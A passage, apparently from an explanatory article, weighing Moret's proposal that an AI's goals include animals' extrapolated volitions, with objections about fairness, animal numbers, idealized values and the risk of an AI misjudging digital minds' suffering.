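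| Animals' extrapolated volitions might be very unlike ours and lead to results we would hate. | Even if predators wanted violence, their potential victims would want much more strongly not to suffer. |
| It would be unfair to people who don't want animals included. | Leaving animals out is unfair to the animals, whom the AI would also affect. |

The reply about fairness is hard to reject. According to Moret, Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong to leave out people who have never heard of AI, though they have no more power over the decision than animals do. But the worry about animals' volitions is more serious than Moret's answer suggests. Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a version of the dog with a brain the size of a galaxy. That seems a strange way to find out what is good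 for a dog. An AI could count a hen's interest in being free from pain without working out what she would want after long reflection.

Another problem is that farmed animals far outnumber people, and insects far outnumber both. If every being's volition had equal influence, human wishes might hardly matter. Giving human wishes more influence would require somebody to decide how much more, and if people decided, animals would again depend partly on human concern.

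The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises another objection, that acting on such heavily idealized values would amount to replacing us with an enhanced version of humanity. Moret answers that the AI would alter only its models of our minds and could leave our actual minds unchanged.

Moret favours the proposal in principle but is not sure that anyone should try to carry it out. An AI that aimed to benefit digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create huge numbers of them in misery, a mistake that an AI indifferent to such minds would be less likely to make. Campaigning for the sentientist version could also provoke a backlash from people who wanted the AI to follow human wishes alone, and leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.
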